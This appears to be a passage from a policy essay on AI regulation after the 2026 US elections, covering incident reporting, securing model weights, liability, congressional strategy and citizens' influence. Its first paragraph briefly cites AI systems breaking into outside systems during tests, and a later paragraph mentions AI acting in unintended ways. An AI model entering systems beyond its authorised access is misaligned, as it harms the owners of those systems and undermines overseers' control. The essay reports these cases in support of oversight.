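Incident reporting comes first because it takes few resources and every other measure depends on it. Legislators have to define what counts as an incident, and the 2026 break-ins show that the definition should include unauthorised entry into outside systems during a test, even if nobody is hurt. Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, the reports would help companies repair ordinary faults. The system is failing if officials learn of incidents from the press, or if reports pile up in an office where nobody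 can interpret them.

Theft of model weights would undermine almost any other policy, because the thief could remove the safeguards and ignore the rules. Todd thinks developers probably can't yet keep out a determined national adversary, but better security would reduce the number of groups that could steal a model and slow down those that still could. A security rule has failed if companies pass an annual inspection but experienced testers can still copy the weights.

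Governments also need their own experts, and these are the hardest to obtain quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division, which could have advised the state's attorney general but not issued fines. Anthropic successfully lobbied to remove it, arguing that its mandate was vague and that it might harm small companies. Saunders concedes that the division might have worked badly, but he thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve it. His argument is better, because a government that waits for a perfect mandate before hiring anyone will have no experts when it needs them. An agency needs the capacity to repeat a developer's tests, not just read the results.

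Some legislators would rely more on liability, making companies pay when their systems cause harm. Anthropic once argued that this should appeal to people who doubt the catastrophic risks, since they could ignore those risks at their own peril. Saunders answers that other people would be in peril too. He also expects the first catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated or disbelieved the risk rather than someone who understood it and didn't care. Liability can still improve everyday safety, but it does little to correct a company's mistaken belief that its model is harmless.

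### What the new Congress could do

The Congress elected in November 2026 is more likely to act on AI than the present one. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats had won 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives, with two races undecided. They will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). According to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report, Lori Trahan will push for independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and for clearer rules on when companies are liable for what their systems do. Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that he plans several AI bills next year, as well as his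 proposed ban on superintelligence.

A strong stand-alone law faces two obstacles, the Senate filibuster and the president's veto. The filibuster lets a minority of senators block a vote on most bills. Overcoming it takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks they could find them, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pushed for action on AI. The veto is much harder to overcome. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat votes to override, that requires 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total, and 28 to 30 House Republicans, depending on the undecided races. Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto", though NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) also quotes his prediction that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

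The most promising subjects are therefore those that already worry both parties. Wiblin thinks some measures could win 70, 80 or even 90 votes in the Senate, such as a duty to secure model weights against Chinese theft and stronger controls on chip exports to China. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" for AI systems. If he is right, Congress could pass much of what officials need under any forecast, but probably not a power to block dangerous models or slow their development.

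Legislators can also attach provisions to bills that the government can't do without, such as the annual defence bill and the 12 bills that fund federal agencies. Wiblin would use such bills to pay for a larger federal testing centre. A president can still veto them, as Trump did with the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him nine days later with large majorities from both parties. So the method works best for modest measures that Republicans would defend, and it can fail if negotiators quietly drop the AI provisions to save the rest of the bill.

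Congress has other powers that don't require the president's signature. Senators can question nominees for posts that deal with AI and reject those whose views they consider reckless. Republicans hold 44 seats, so they need at least six votes from the other side to confirm anyone, even if the vice-president breaks the tie. Committees can summon executives to testify under oath, as Greg Casar has proposed. In October, Democrats on House committees asked five companies to describe their security practices and report cases where their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. From January they will be able to back such questions with subpoenas. Wiblin suggests asking which models the companies are training now, how much compute they are using, and what evidence Anthropic has that automating more of its research is safe. A hearing is wasted if it produces only clips for television, but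 specific questions like these produce evidence that legislators can use.

Legislators should also draft bills they can't pass yet. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and Wiblin expects a great deal to be decided in the days after a shocking incident. He warns that many of the people making those decisions will know little about AI and may want to punish the companies, and he expects the slogan to be a ban on superintelligence. A slogan doesn't specify what is illegal or how inspectors would detect it. A bill that does both, written while critics have time to find its mistakes, would be much safer than a law written in a week.

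### Citizens and users

Voting has the clearest effect, because it decides who holds the powers just described. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors expected the new Congress to slow AI development. In one North Carolina race, the Democrat Chuck Hubbard led the Republican Virginia Foxx by only 330 votes after a recount, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. But a single vote rarely decides a race, and the Democrats would have won the House without that seat.

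A vote also shows little about the voter's views on AI. Exit polls reported by CBS News link the result mainly to the economy, and Wiblin, who has good reason to stress AI's importance, ranks it only about fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. The new majority's plans for its first 100 days focus on the cost of living. Voters who care about AI therefore need to say so separately, preferably by asking candidates about a specific measure. Asking whether a candidate would vote for compulsory incident reports is better than asking whether they support safe AI, because nearly every candidate will say yes to the second question.

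Public opinion already favours regulation, which limits what further persuasion can achieve. Wiblin cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Yet Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. Too few voters seem willing to reward or punish politicians over the issue. People have, however, connected data centres with their own bills, and Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, has made protecting consumers from higher electricity costs one of his priorities. This is evidence that complaints can change the agenda, but that priority does not address the safety of AI models.

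Speaking publicly can also influence companies directly, as it did when OpenAI withdrew its threats to departing staff. Saunders thinks the public should demand a voice in private decisions that could cause a disaster, and should work out in advance how those decisions ought to be made. People who will never make these decisions can still help establish what the decision-makers have to justify. This influence is slow and hard to trace, and a campaigner can easily mistake attention for progress. A petition or protest has achieved something when it makes a legislator or company answer a question they would rather have avoided.

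Choosing which AI products to use or refuse has the least effect on developers, since even a million cancelled subscriptions would remove only a small part of a large company's revenue. The choice matters more for people who build on the models or teach others to use them. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the designer Matuschak (2023) noticed this when he began to have ideas for systems based on language models. AI risk had seemed to him like somebody else's problem, but now he wondered whether designing such systems, or even talking about their potential, would make it worse. He was excited about the technology and objected mainly to its speed, and giving it up might have meant giving up his career. He leaves the question open in his notes.

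What a product designer can reasonably be expected to do depends on how many people would use the product. One designer's prototype hardly affects the demand for frontier models, but a popular product might bring a developer millions of customers and help to pay for the next training run. The designer of a popular product could choose an older model that is good enough, or avoid publicising uses that reward dangerous capabilities. Organisations that buy AI in bulk have even more power. A hospital group or a city government can refuse to sign a contract unless the developer promises to report incidents and accept an outside audit, and can cancel the contract if the developer breaks that promise.
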